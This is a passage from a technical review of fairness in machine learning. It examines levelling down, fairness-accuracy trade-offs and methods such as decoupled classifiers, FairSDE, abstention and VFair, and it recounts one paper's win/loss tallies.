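Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, had already shown that a stricter fairness constraint can leave everyone worse off. They studied support vector machines, which separate two classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who get a positive decision. Their constraint limits the covariance between group membership and a person's distance from the line.

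Tightening the limit moves the decision boundary, but a person's decision changes only if the boundary moves past them. A small enough tightening changes no decisions, so neither group benefits, even though the model fits the data less well. With further tightening, the first person affected may lose a positive decision. That person's group is then worse off, the other group is no better off, and the model fits the data even less well.

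Hu and Chen tested this on Adult, a set of American census records that researchers use to predict income, with men and women as the groups. As the constraint tightened, welfare sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and some stricter settings left both sexes worse off than looser ones did. They conclude that a decision-maker who always prefers the "fairer" classifier will sometimes reject a Pareto improvement.

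The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Some of the losses might also come from using the covariance as a proxy for the gap in positive decisions. But the lending example shows that both groups can lose even when the constraint applies directly to approval rates.

### Levelling down in image classifiers

Neural networks add a difficulty that ideal classifiers do not have. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, point out that a large network can fit its training images almost perfectly. Its training error is then close to zero for every group, so a constraint that compares error rates on the training data is satisfied from the start. The gap appears only on new images, where it comes almost entirely from variance (error due to chance in the training sample):

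$$\text{gap} \approx |V_A - V_B|$$

Training data alone cannot show which group will have the larger variance. Many methods were nevertheless reported to have smaller gaps on new images, and Zietlow and colleagues suspected that these methods made the networks worse for everyone to get that result.

Zietlow and colleagues tested seven existing methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The sensitive attribute was sex, as annotated in the dataset. The networks predicted 13 characteristics, such as glasses or a smile, and most of the networks were versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time. The researchers compared each method with an unconstrained network from the same code and averaged the results over the 13 characteristics.

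All seven methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served sex, by 0.1 to 5.1 percentage points. The smallest of these losses could be due to chance. The two largest came from a penalty on the gap in true positive rates and from FairMixup, which smooths a network's predictions across blends of examples from the two groups.

| Network | True positive rate, higher and lower group | Gap | Worst-group accuracy |
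|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for the penalty | 74%, 61% | 13 points | 90.1% |
| With the penalty | 56%, 52% | 4 points | 87.9% |
| Baseline for FairMixup | 81%, 73% | 8 points | 91.4% |
| With FairMixup | 48%, 44% | 4 points | 86.4% |

Both methods narrowed the gap by detecting fewer positives in both groups. A paper that reported only the gap and the overall accuracy would present this as a small sacrifice for fairness.

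Some methods did not fit this pattern. One raised accuracy for the better-served sex by 0.03 points. Two others reduced accuracy for both sexes but raised the lower group's true positive rate, in one case from 57% to 66%.

Zietlow and colleagues also tried adding synthetic images to the training data to reduce variance. Accuracy rose slightly for both sexes, from 90.1% to 90.4% for the sex with lower accuracy, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 13 to 15 points. The change therefore improved fairness without harm when fairness was measured by worst-group accuracy, but reduced fairness when it was measured by equality of true positive rates.

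### When the data misrepresent a group

*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness does not have to reduce accuracy, and that the apparent trade-off comes from data that describe one group less well than another. In its main example, applicants are selected by exam score, and half of them are qualified. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified applicants average 4 in both groups, while unqualified ones average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group. The exam therefore separates qualified from unqualified applicants less clearly in the disadvantaged group.

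The best cutoff is 2.5 for the disadvantaged group and 2 for the advantaged group. The normal distribution gives these error rates:

| Cutoffs, disadvantaged and advantaged | Qualified applicants rejected | Error, disadvantaged | Error, advantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2 | 6.7%, 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 6.7%, 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| 2 and 2 | 2.3%, 2.3% | 9.1% | 2.3% |

Equal opportunity requires the same rejection rate for qualified applicants in both groups. Raising the advantaged group's cutoff achieves this by levelling down, since more decisions about that group are wrong and the other group gains nothing. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cutoff admits more of its qualified applicants, but also so many unqualified ones that the total error for that group rises.

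Dutta and colleagues then prove that there is always a hypothetical "ideal" population for which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In this example, unqualified applicants in the ideal population average a score of 0 in both groups. A cutoff of 2 would then be best for both groups, with an error rate of 2.3% in each. They propose measuring accuracy on such ideal data instead of the biased data.

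The theorem does not show that the ideal population is the real one, and more than one ideal population may fit. Dutta and colleagues also assume that the labels are correct, so the 9.1% error rate reflects actual mistakes about applicants. Under the no-harm constraint, the lower cutoff therefore still harms the disadvantaged group.

The case for a constraint would be stronger if the labels were wrong. Suppose doctors in the screening example had overlooked some cases in group B, so that the 100 people with a recorded probability of 40% really had a probability of 60%. Flagging them would add 20 errors according to the records but would actually prevent 20. A constraint could then improve accuracy for B while appearing to reduce it. A developer would need evidence from outside the dataset to know that the labels were wrong.

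Dutta and colleagues also describe collecting more information as a remedy that works on the actual population. A new measurement helps a group if it adds information about the true label. In their example, a second test on which qualified members of the disadvantaged group average 2 and unqualified members average 1 would reduce that group's lowest possible error from 6.7% to 5.7%. The advantaged group's error would stay at 2.3%, so the gap would narrow and neither group would be worse off. If the decision-maker also imposed equal opportunity by changing the disadvantaged group's cutoff, that group's error would be 7.3%, higher than before the second test.

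### Four public programmes with little loss of accuracy

The best-known practical evidence against a trade-off comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four settings in which an organisation can help only a limited number of cases:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of being jailed in Johnson County, Kansas
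- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- help for 1,000 classroom projects at risk of missing their target on DonorsChoose, an American crowdfunding site

The researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that turned out to need help. They measured fairness by recall (the true positive rate), the share of a group's cases in need that were selected. Without correction, recall in the Kansas programme was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%.

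Rodolfa and colleagues gave each group its own threshold, chosen to equalise recall while keeping the list the same length. They set the thresholds on past data and tested them on later cases. Recall became much more equal. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any setting, and none of these changes was statistically significant. With five to ten test periods per setting, the tests could have missed a small loss in precision, but a large one is unlikely.

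These results concern the programme as a whole. The list has a fixed length, so one group can gain places only if another loses them. Suppose 60% of the people just above and just below the cutoff in Kansas need help. Moving 50 places from white to non-white residents leaves precision unchanged, but 30 non-white residents who need help replace 30 white residents who also need it. This may well be a fairer use of the budget, but it fails the no-harm constraint if harm means lower recall. Yang and colleagues prove the same pattern for classifiers that can use group membership.

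Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that precision stayed about the same because the lists were short. A short list has a high cutoff, with many people in need on both sides of it, so swapping some for others barely lowers precision. They expect larger losses where resources are less scarce or where the data are much less predictive for one group, as in the exam example.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers count different things. Rodolfa and colleagues count correct selections across all groups, Hu and Chen count positive decisions within each group, and Zietlow and colleagues mainly count each group's errors. A programme can keep its total number of correct selections constant while one group gets fewer, and a group can receive more positive decisions while the model makes more mistakes about it. Dutta and colleagues disagree with the others about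 which population to use when counting errors.

In the proofs about ideal classifiers, the unconstrained model is already the best possible, so a constraint cannot improve it. Real models fall short of this ideal, and Mittelstadt and colleagues name two broad situations in which a constraint need not level down. One is when the developer has failed to select the best model, and the other is when the model is too simple to treat the groups differently. In the first situation, a constraint might improve results for every group only by leading to a model that a more careful search would have found without it. An apparent gain without harm is therefore weak evidence for a fairness method unless the developer tuned the baseline as well as the constrained model.

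## Methods designed to avoid harming any group

Exact ERM is already Pareto optimal within its family of models on the training data, so methods designed to avoid harm have to use a different approach. Most of them give each group its own model. Others keep a single model but withhold its predictions in some cases, choose new training data for it, or change how training treats large individual losses.

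### Why separate models help some groups and hurt others

A linear model that receives the sensitive attribute as an extra input may still fail one group, as in the second constructed dataset of Ustun and colleagues, because it has to give every other feature the same weight for everyone. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, measure the damage by the cost of coupling, which is the largest possible difference between the loss of the best single model and the loss of the best set of separate models:

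$$\max_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h) \; - \min_{h_1, \dots, h_K \in \mathcal{H}} R(h_1, \dots, h_K) \Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ ranges over all possible populations and $K$ is the number of groups. With two groups, the worst-case increase in error is at least 25 percentage points for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size. The increase may be much smaller in a real population.

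Separate models, also called decoupled classifiers, remove the compromise, but each has fewer cases to learn from. A model for the older patients in HAM10000 would lose 71% of the training images. Dwork and colleagues deal with this through transfer learning, in which a group's model also learns from other people's data at a reduced weight. The model for group $a$ minimises

$$n_a \hat{R}_a(h) + \theta \, n_{-a} \hat{R}_{-a}(h), \qquad 0 \le \theta \le 1$$

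where $n_{-a}$ is the number of cases from all other groups and $\hat{R}_{-a}$ is the average loss on them. Setting $\theta$ to 0 uses only the group's own data, and setting it to 1 pools everyone's.

The best weight depends on how much the groups differ. Let $\Delta$ be the most by which two groups can disagree about how much better one model is than another, and let $c$ be a number that grows slowly with the size of the family of models. With high probability, the group's error exceeds that of its best possible model by no more than

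$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{n_a}} \;\text{ with its own data,} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{c}{n}} + \frac{n_{-a}}{n}\Delta \;\text{ with pooled data}$$

If a group has 1,000 of the 10,000 cases in a dataset and $c$ is 20, its own data guarantee an error within 14 percentage points of the best, while pooled data guarantee one within 4.5 points plus $0.9\Delta$. Pooling gives the better guarantee unless $\Delta$ is above about 11 points. By this calculation, a group should ignore other groups' data only once it has at least $c/\Delta^2$ cases, so halving the difference between groups quadruples the number required.

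Dwork and colleagues tried the approach on 47 public datasets, using linear regression as the model and an arbitrary yes-or-no feature as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute. Separate models did clearly worse than a single model on a number of the datasets when trained without transfer learning. With transfer learning, separate models reduced the loss on many datasets and increased it on far fewer. But the loss in these tests was the average of the two groups' losses, so it could fall even if one group was worse off.

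Separate models do not rule out levelling down either, because the developer still has to choose a combination of them. Suppose the developer minimises a mixture of the total loss and the gap, $(1-\lambda)(R_1 + R_2) + \lambda\,|R_1 - R_2|$. If group 1 is better served, this equals

$$R_2 + (1 - 2\lambda)\,R_1$$

When $\lambda$ exceeds one half, the coefficient of $R_1$ is negative, so the developer can improve the objective by adding errors for group 1. Dwork and colleagues compare this to a teacher who deliberately misteaches the stronger students because no curriculum can bring the weaker ones up to their level in one semester.

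### A tree of groups, tested for harm

Ustun and colleagues use the data to decide which groups should have their own models. Their procedure starts with one pooled model and looks for a sensitive attribute to split on, such as sex. It trains a new model on each part, then considers splitting the parts again. At each step it chooses the split least likely to violate rationality or envy-freeness, according to a formula based on group sizes and differences in training error. The splits form a tree. If the first split is by sex and the second divides only the men by age, the tree has three models for four groups, and younger and older women share one.

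The guarantees hold on the training data because the procedure finds the linear classifier with the fewest errors on each group's cases. It does this with an integer program (an optimisation in which some variables are yes-or-no choices). The pooled classifier and the other groups' classifiers belong to the same linear family, so none of them can make fewer errors on those cases. Logistic regression offers no such guarantee because it minimises a smooth substitute for the number of errors.

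Results on the training data may not hold for new cases, so the procedure saves the tree after every split and tests each saved tree on data held back from training. For every group, it uses McNemar's test to compare the assigned model with the pooled model and with the other models in the tree. The test counts only people whom one model classifies correctly and the other does not. The procedure discards any tree with statistically significant evidence of harm to a group, then picks the remaining tree with the lowest worst-group error. Ustun and colleagues describe keeping a tree unless the test detects harm as an optimistic approach, and the test could miss harm to a small group.

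They tested the procedure on five tabular datasets, grouping people by combinations of attributes such as sex, immigrant status and marital status. The table gives the results of the version that minimises errors exactly. The last two columns compare this version with the pooled model, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Outcome predicted | Cases | Groups | Models in final tree | Largest gain for a group | Change in gap |
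|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 49,440 | 12 | 9 | 10.0 | +1.9 |
| Sleep apnea | 3,016 | 6 | 2 | 30.8 | −6.8 |
| Rearrest | 7,168 | 6 | 2 | 2.2 | −2.6 |
| Lung cancer | 62,916 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | +0.8 |
| Rearrest for a violent crime | 10,960 | 6 | 6 | 14.4 | −8.4 |

On the test data, this version had no statistically significant violation of rationality or envy-freeness on any of the five datasets. The same procedure with logistic regression had at least one violation on four of them. Fitting a separate logistic regression to each group, with no tree and no tests, produced violations on three.

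The 30.8-point gain for one group in the sleep apnea data is probably an overestimate. The test set had about 750 people in six groups, and the largest of six noisy estimates tends to be too high. Still, a gain of that size is hard to dismiss, especially as the final tree had only two models. The gap widened on the income and lung cancer data, so those two results satisfy rationality but not fairness without harm as measured by the gap.

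### Learning the groups instead of choosing them

A tree of this kind needs to know people's sensitive attributes, which hospitals may have to remove before they share patient records. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, let an algorithm form the groups. A neural network sorts people into $K$ groups using their other features, and each group gets its own logistic regression. The algorithm trains everything together to maximise

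$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big\{ \big[\hat{R}_k(h_0) - \hat{R}_k(h_k)\big] + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[\hat{R}_k(h_j) - \hat{R}_k(h_k)\big] \Big\}$$

The first bracket is group $k$'s advantage over the pooled model $h_0$, and the second is its advantage over using group $j$'s model. In practice, Cai and colleagues optimise a simpler substitute that gradient methods can handle. They also add a penalty for unequal group sizes, because without it the network tends to put most people in the same group.

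With two groups, the substitute applies a penalty of three units when the model for a person's own group is wrong about them, and a reward of one unit when the other group's model is wrong about them. This pushes the models to specialise, but the score can also improve because a model gets worse for people who never use it, which benefits nobody.

Cai and colleagues prove that the objective measured on a sample is probably close to its true value. With two groups, keeping the difference between these values to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires about 9,900 people in the smaller group. The proof assumes that the models are fixed in advance, so it applies better to a new sample than to the data used to build them. The objective is an average over groups, so a large advantage for one group can offset harm to another. Cai and colleagues also show that learned groups can do at least as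 well on this objective as groups based on a sensitive attribute, provided the network can reproduce the grouping by that attribute.

Any protection applies to the learned groups, which may not match the demographic ones. A learned group's error rate can fall while the women in it do worse, just as the average for all women can improve while older women do worse.

The experiments used five datasets on income, rearrest, violent rearrest, credit risk and bank marketing. They add to the evidence that separate models can backfire, since splitting people by one sensitive attribute reduced overall accuracy on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 4.8 points compared with the pooled model. The largest loss was on the credit data, which cover only 1,000 people. Splitting people into two learned groups increased accuracy by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Part of that increase may come from having a neural network in the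 system, since the pooled model was a logistic regression. A single neural network would have been a more demanding baseline.

Cai and colleagues also report no violations of rationality or envy-freeness on three of the datasets. This result is weaker than it looks. They took the figures from the point in training when accuracy on the test data was highest, and they checked two learned groups, while Ustun and colleagues checked six or twelve demographic groups. Their comparison also omits the error-minimising version of the tree, which had no detected violations on those datasets either.

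### FairSDE: an expert for each group, with ERM as the fallback

Medical images make separate models harder to train. Tan and colleagues took a network trained by ERM and gave each group its own final layer. On HAM10000, AUC for the worse-served age group fell from 75.1% to 73.7%. On Harvard-GF, a set of eye scans for detecting glaucoma, AUC for the worse-served sex rose from 80.5% to 84.2%. Tan and colleagues attribute the different results to group balance, since Harvard-GF has nearly equal numbers of men and women.

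Their own method, FairSDE (Fair Selective Demographic Experts), also changes the representation, which is the list of numbers that a network computes from an image before its final layer makes the prediction. All groups share the network, but training makes it represent their images differently, and each group has a separate final layer. The network and a group's final layer together form that group's "expert". Training minimises a sum of four losses:

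$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{virt}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong diagnoses, applied to the final layer of the patient's group.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$ is low when a small additional network can tell the patient's group from the representation. Adversarial fairness methods aim for the opposite and try to hide the group.
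- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{virt}}$ pulls each image towards a learned centre for its combination of group and diagnosis, such as "older, malignant".
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ draws images with the same combination closer together and pushes them away from the centres of other combinations.

The centres seem to matter most. When Tan and colleagues removed them in a test on chest X-rays, the overall AUC fell to that of ERM.

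An expert can still be worse than the pooled model, especially for a small group. FairSDE therefore compares the two on the validation data and chooses one for each group. Under the greedy rule, each group gets whichever model performs better on its own validation cases. The second rule considers the groups together and solves an integer program. Let $v_a$ be 1 if group $a$ gets its expert and 0 if it gets the ERM model, let $\alpha_a$ be the accuracy that results, and let $p_a$ be the group's share of the population:

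$$\begin{aligned} \min_{v,\,\Delta} \quad & \Delta - \lambda \sum_a p_a\, \alpha_a \\ \text{subject to} \quad & \alpha_a = v_a\, \alpha_{\text{expert},a} + (1 - v_a)\, \alpha_{\text{erm},a} && \text{for every group } a \\ & \alpha_a \ge \alpha_{\text{erm},a} && \text{for every group } a \\ & \Delta \ge \alpha_a - \alpha_{a'} && \text{for all groups } a, a' \\ & v_a \in \{0, 1\} && \text{for every group } a \end{aligned}$$

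The second constraint is the no-harm constraint, and the third makes $\Delta$ the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much overall accuracy counts relative to a smaller gap. With two groups there are only four combinations to compare, so a computer can find the exact solution immediately. For the medical datasets, Tan and colleagues measure performance by AUC instead of accuracy.

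Both rules satisfy the no-harm constraint on the validation data, but the greedy rule accepts any improvement for the better-served group, while the integer program may not. With two groups, a one-point improvement for the better-served group adds one point to the gap in the program's objective, and this is offset by $\lambda p_a$. The program rejects the improvement whenever $\lambda p_a$ is less than 1.

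As an example, the table gives AUCs on the test data from one of the three trials on Harvard-GF, with the two sexes as groups.

| Selection in trial 2 | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM for both groups | 79.98% | 82.90% | 2.92 points |
| Experts for both groups | 80.38% | 83.83% | 3.45 points |
| Greedy rule (ERM for group 1, expert for group 2) | 79.98% | 83.83% | 3.85 points |
| Integer program (ERM for both groups) | 79.98% | 82.90% | 2.92 points |

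The greedy rule satisfied the no-harm constraint without improving either measure of fairness. The worst-group AUC stayed at 79.98%, and the gap widened from 2.92 to 3.85 points because only the better-served group gained. The integer program avoided widening the gap by keeping the ERM model for both groups, so neither group gained.

The greedy rule also missed an improvement for Group 1. It chose ERM because the group's expert had done worse on the validation data, but the expert was 0.4 points better on the test data. Harvard-GF has only 300 validation patients across both sexes, and a sample that small can easily put two similar models in the wrong order. The same mistake could lead the rule to choose an expert that harms a group.

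FairSDE thus guarantees that no group does worse than under ERM on the validation cases. For new patients, Tan and colleagues assume that the validation and test data come from the same distribution, and warn that the selection may fail if the population changes. Averaged over three trials, FairSDE did at least as well as ERM on all three medical and both face datasets. The improvements are often small. On HAM10000, AUC for the worse-served age group rose from 75.1% to 76.0%, and the gap narrowed from 13.1 to 12.2 points.

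### Abstaining from some predictions

A classifier can also avoid errors by leaving difficult cases to a person. In *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm*, Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024) start with a trained classifier and use an integer program to decide, for each training case, whether the classifier should answer or abstain. The constraints keep every group's accuracy at its original level and bring a chosen fairness measure within a limit the developer sets. A second model then learns to imitate these decisions so that the system can handle new, unlabeled cases.

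The program can enforce its constraints only on the training cases, so the protection on new cases depends on how well the second model imitates the program's decisions. Tan and colleagues note that researchers have tested the method mainly on simple tabular data, and that the need for human decisions limits its wider use.

Accuracy on the cases that a classifier answers does not show what happens to the others. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of group A and on 200 of the 1,000 people in group B. It now abstains on 200 people in B, of whom it would have misclassified 100. Its error rate on the remaining 800 is 12.5%, and the gap between the groups appears to shrink from 10 points to 2.5. What group B really gains depends on the doctors who take over the 200 cases:

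| Doctors' error rate on the 200 cases | Total errors in B | Error rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 12% |
| 50% | 200 | 20% |
| 60% | 220 | 22% |

Group B is better off only if the doctors make fewer mistakes on these cases than the classifier would have. That is plausible when they can order another test, but less so when the images are poor or the disease is hard to recognise. Even a correct decision may come later, and in this example only group B has to wait. Abstaining can therefore move the harm to the people whose cases the classifier passes on. To claim that no group is worse off, a developer has to count the errors and delays in those cases too, and report how often the classifier abstains in each group.

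Other work suggests that abstention needs this kind of scrutiny. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021), a paper on the same problem, cites a finding by Jones and colleagues that using the same rejection threshold for every group can produce large differences in risk between groups. The benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024) tested classifiers that abstain when they are too uncertain. Abstaining reduced the error rate but did not make predictions more balanced between groups, and in one comparison methods that never abstained scored best on five of six fairness measures. The benchmark also notes that a classifier can look nearly perfect if it answers almost no cases. The classifiers it tested abstained because of uncertainty alone, so the results do not carry over directly to a method that chooses its abstentions to meet a fairness target.

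### Choosing which data to collect

More data can help every group, if a developer knows which cases to collect. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Without Harm: An Influence-Guided Active Sampling Approach*, assume a small labelled training set, a large pool of unlabelled cases and a limited budget for labelling. Sensitive attributes are known only for a small validation set. Their method, fair influential sampling, estimates how training on a new case $z'$ would change the model's performance on the validation cases $z_i$:

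$$\text{Infl}_{\text{acc}}(z') \approx -\eta \sum_i \big\langle \nabla \ell(z'),\, \nabla \ell(z_i) \big\rangle \qquad \text{Infl}_{\text{fair}}(z') \approx -\eta \sum_i \big\langle \nabla \ell(z'),\, \nabla \phi(z_i) \big\rangle$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $\phi$ is a smooth measure of unfairness and $\eta$ is the size of a training step. A gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which a quantity changes fastest as the model's parameters change. If the gradients for the new case and the validation cases point the same way, training on the new case should reduce the validation loss, and the influence is negative.

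The method first predicts a label for each unlabeled case in the pool. Among the cases that should worsen neither accuracy nor fairness, it selects those that should reduce unfairness the most. Annotators then supply the true labels, the method discards cases that no longer qualify, and training continues on the rest.

Checking accuracy is necessary because making training data fairer can make them less representative. Pang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the difference between a group's risk and the overall risk. One part of the bound shrinks as the training data become more balanced between groups, while another grows as the data become less like the population the model will be used on. Collecting many cases from a small group can therefore reduce the first part and increase the second.

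The method rejects an updated model if its overall validation accuracy falls too far below that of the model trained on the initial data. This check does not protect each group separately, and it uses a low baseline. Tan and colleagues point out that the method compares a model with earlier stages of its own training, not with an ERM model trained on all the data.

Pang and colleagues tested the method on celebrity photographs, census records and data on rearrests. In most settings it produced a smaller gap between groups in positive decisions or true positive rates than other ways of choosing data, at similar overall accuracy. Tan and colleagues compared an adapted version with full ERM, which is ordinary training on all the labelled data. On Harvard-GF, the adapted version raised AUC for the worse-served sex from 80.5% to 82.7%. For recognising straight hair in celebrity photographs, it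 lowered accuracy for the worse-served sex from 77.6% to 76.6%. A developer who already has labels for all the data may therefore harm a group by using this method instead.

### Making individual losses more equal

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, use no sensitive attributes in training. The name refers to the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst-off. If every person had the same loss, every possible group would have the same average loss. Their method, VFair, therefore reduces the spread of individual losses, measured by the standard deviation, while limiting the average:

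$$\min_h \; \sqrt{\text{Var}\big[\ell(h(X), Y)\big]} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X), Y)\big] \le \delta$$

The limit $\delta$ matters because a useless model can easily achieve equal losses. A model that predicts 0.5 for every yes-or-no outcome has a squared error of 0.25 for everyone. One method that Wang and colleagues compared against their own produced almost exactly this result on two datasets.

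Training has to reduce both the average $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the losses. At each step, VFair moves the parameters against $\lambda \nabla\mu + \nabla\sigma$, where

$$\lambda = \max\left(1 - \frac{\nabla\mu \cdot \nabla\sigma}{\lVert\nabla\mu\rVert^2},\; \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

When reducing the spread would increase the average, the first term makes $\lambda$ large enough to cancel the increase. The second term prevents any person's loss from getting a negative weight, because a negative weight would reward the model for making a larger error on that person. In effect, the method gives more weight to people with large losses.

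Keeping the spread of individual losses small protects large groups better than small ones. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the population, its average loss can differ from the overall average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual losses. This limit is one standard deviation for a group that makes up half the population and three for a group that makes up 10%.

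"Harmless" here means that the average loss over everyone does not rise, which is a much weaker requirement than the no-harm constraint. With two groups, these requirements can even conflict, because the overall loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses. If it stays the same while the gap narrows, the better-served group must be worse off. The results show a similar pattern with more groups. The table compares ERM with VFair on three prediction tasks, using squared errors multiplied by 100.

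| Task and groups | Average error | Lowest group error | Highest group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school outcomes, by sex and race | 12.88 → 12.95 | 12.42 → 12.45 | 19.75 → 19.08 |
| Rearrest, by sex and race | 23.08 → 23.15 | 21.99 → 22.90 | 24.49 → 23.83 |
| Age from a photograph, by sex | 4.25 → 3.57 | 4.17 → 3.51 | 4.32 → 3.63 |

On the rearrest data, the average error barely changed and the highest group error fell, but the lowest group error rose by about 4%, so the group with the lowest error under ERM was worse off. The increase on the law school data was too small to mean much. The age task was the only one that met the standard of fairness without harm, because errors fell for both groups and the gap between them narrowed. The average error also fell on that task.

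Wang and colleagues found little improvement when they measured performance by classification accuracy. Accuracy changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold, so a model can make individual losses much more equal without correcting any decisions.

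## Counting wins and losses across datasets and sensitive attributes

Tan and colleagues summarize their evidence for FairSDE by counting its wins and losses against ERM. They tested the method on three medical datasets: the skin lesions of HAM10000, the eye scans of Harvard-GF, and 51,450 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They grouped the patients in each dataset in two ways, by sex and by age for the skin lesions and by sex and by race for the other two, which gives six comparisons.

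Each comparison has three results, all averaged over three training runs. Overall AUC counts as "utility", while the AUC of the worst-served group and the gap between groups both count as "fairness". The six comparisons on the medical collections therefore produce 6 utility results and 12 fairness results. A result is a win if the AUC is higher or the gap is narrower than ERM's.

FairSDE won all of them, 6–0 and 12–0. Four more comparisons on face photographs, which used accuracy instead of AUC, ended 4–0 and 8–0. Tan and colleagues conclude that FairSDE is the only method in their study that consistently achieves fairness without harm.

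### A recount

The same tables include seven other methods:

- Adversarial training hides the patient's group from the network's representation.
- CFL and FSCL+ pull the representations of similar cases together.
- FIN rescales image features separately for each group.
- GroupDRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss.
- Fair influential sampling, here in its adapted version, selects training cases.
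- Decoupled classifiers give each group its own final layer.

For several of these methods the printed tallies do not match the individual results in the same table. The medical results give these counts of wins and losses:

| Method | Overall AUC, printed | Overall AUC, recounted | Fairness, printed | Fairness, recounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairSDE | 6–0 | 6–0 | 12–0 | 12–0 |
| Adversarial training | 1–5 | 1–5 | 9–3 | 7–5 |
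| CFL | 4–2 | 5–1 | 9–3 | 6–6 |
| FSCL+ | 2–4 | 2–4 | 8–4 | 4–8 |
| FIN | 1–5 | 1–5 | 8–4 | 4–8 |
| GroupDRO | 2–4 | 2–4 | 9–3 | 9–3 |
| Fair influential sampling | 2–4 | 4–2 | 11–1 | 8–4 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 3–3 | 3–3 | 10–2 | 7–5 |

Each printed fairness tally equals twelve minus the number of times the method lowered worst-group AUC, so a wider gap apparently counted as a win. The seven rivals widened the gap in 19 of their 42 comparisons. FSCL+ widened it in four of its six, yet its printed record is 8–4. GroupDRO's tally is right because it narrowed the gap every time. The utility errors look like simple slips, and the figures for fair influential sampling may be reversed.

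The face results contain similar errors:

| Method | Overall accuracy | Fairness, printed | Fairness, recounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSDE | 4–0 | 8–0 | 8–0 |
| Adversarial training | 0–4 | 4–4 | 3–5 |
| CFL | 3–1 | 6–2 | 3–5 |
| FSCL+ | 3–1 | 8–0 | 8–0 |
| FIN | 0–4 | 4–4 | 1–7 |
| GroupDRO | 1–3 | 7–1 | 8–0 |
| Fair influential sampling | 0–4 | 4–4 | 3–5 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 1–3 | 2–6 | 3–5 |

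The original table marks one of GroupDRO's gaps as a decline, although that gap narrowed from 6.3 to 2.2 points. Correcting this gives GroupDRO one more win.

None of this changes FairSDE's record. Its lead on medical fairness grows, because the runner-up is now GroupDRO at 9–3 instead of fair influential sampling at 11–1, but its lead on overall AUC shrinks, because CFL lost only once.

The tally also depends on which fairness measures it includes. Tan and colleagues leave out equalized odds, which they report in an appendix. On that measure, FairSDE beats ERM in five of the six medical comparisons and ties in the sixth, skin lesions by age, where both score 89.64%.

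### How a method can win every comparison and still harm a group

The no-harm constraint concerns each group's own risk, and the tally leaves out one of the two groups. It includes the worst-served group's AUC, but not the better-served group's. With two groups, the missing figure is easy to recover:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{higher}} = \text{AUC}_{\text{lower}} + \text{gap}$$

The table applies this to four of the rivals' results. Each cell shows the change from ERM to the fairness method. The last row gives accuracy, and the other rows give AUC.

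| Method and comparison | Overall | Lower group | Higher group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled classifiers, chest X-rays by race | 82.28% → 82.32% | 81.70% → 81.89% | 82.14% → 82.03% | 0.44 → 0.14 |
| FIN, eye scans by sex | 81.60% → 81.67% | 80.54% → 80.77% | 82.90% → 82.82% | 2.36 → 2.05 |
| GroupDRO, skin lesions by sex | 84.07% → 84.45% | 82.78% → 83.42% | 85.54% → 85.59% | 2.76 → 2.17 |
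| GroupDRO, hair type by sex | 81.28% → 79.63% | 77.60% → 78.35% | 83.92% → 80.55% | 6.32 → 2.20 |

The first three rows have the same tally, one utility win and two fairness wins each, but only GroupDRO's result on skin lesions meets the criterion. In the two rows above it, the higher figure fell. Those losses are about a tenth of a point and could easily be due to chance, so they do not establish that decoupled classifiers or FIN harmed anyone. Still, they show that a method could harm a group and get a perfect score in the tally.

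The hair result is more serious because GroupDRO won both fairness comparisons while accuracy for the better-served sex fell by 3.4 points. On faces, it won all eight fairness comparisons, but accuracy for the better-served group fell in three of the four pairs. Only the separate utility column gives any sign of these losses.

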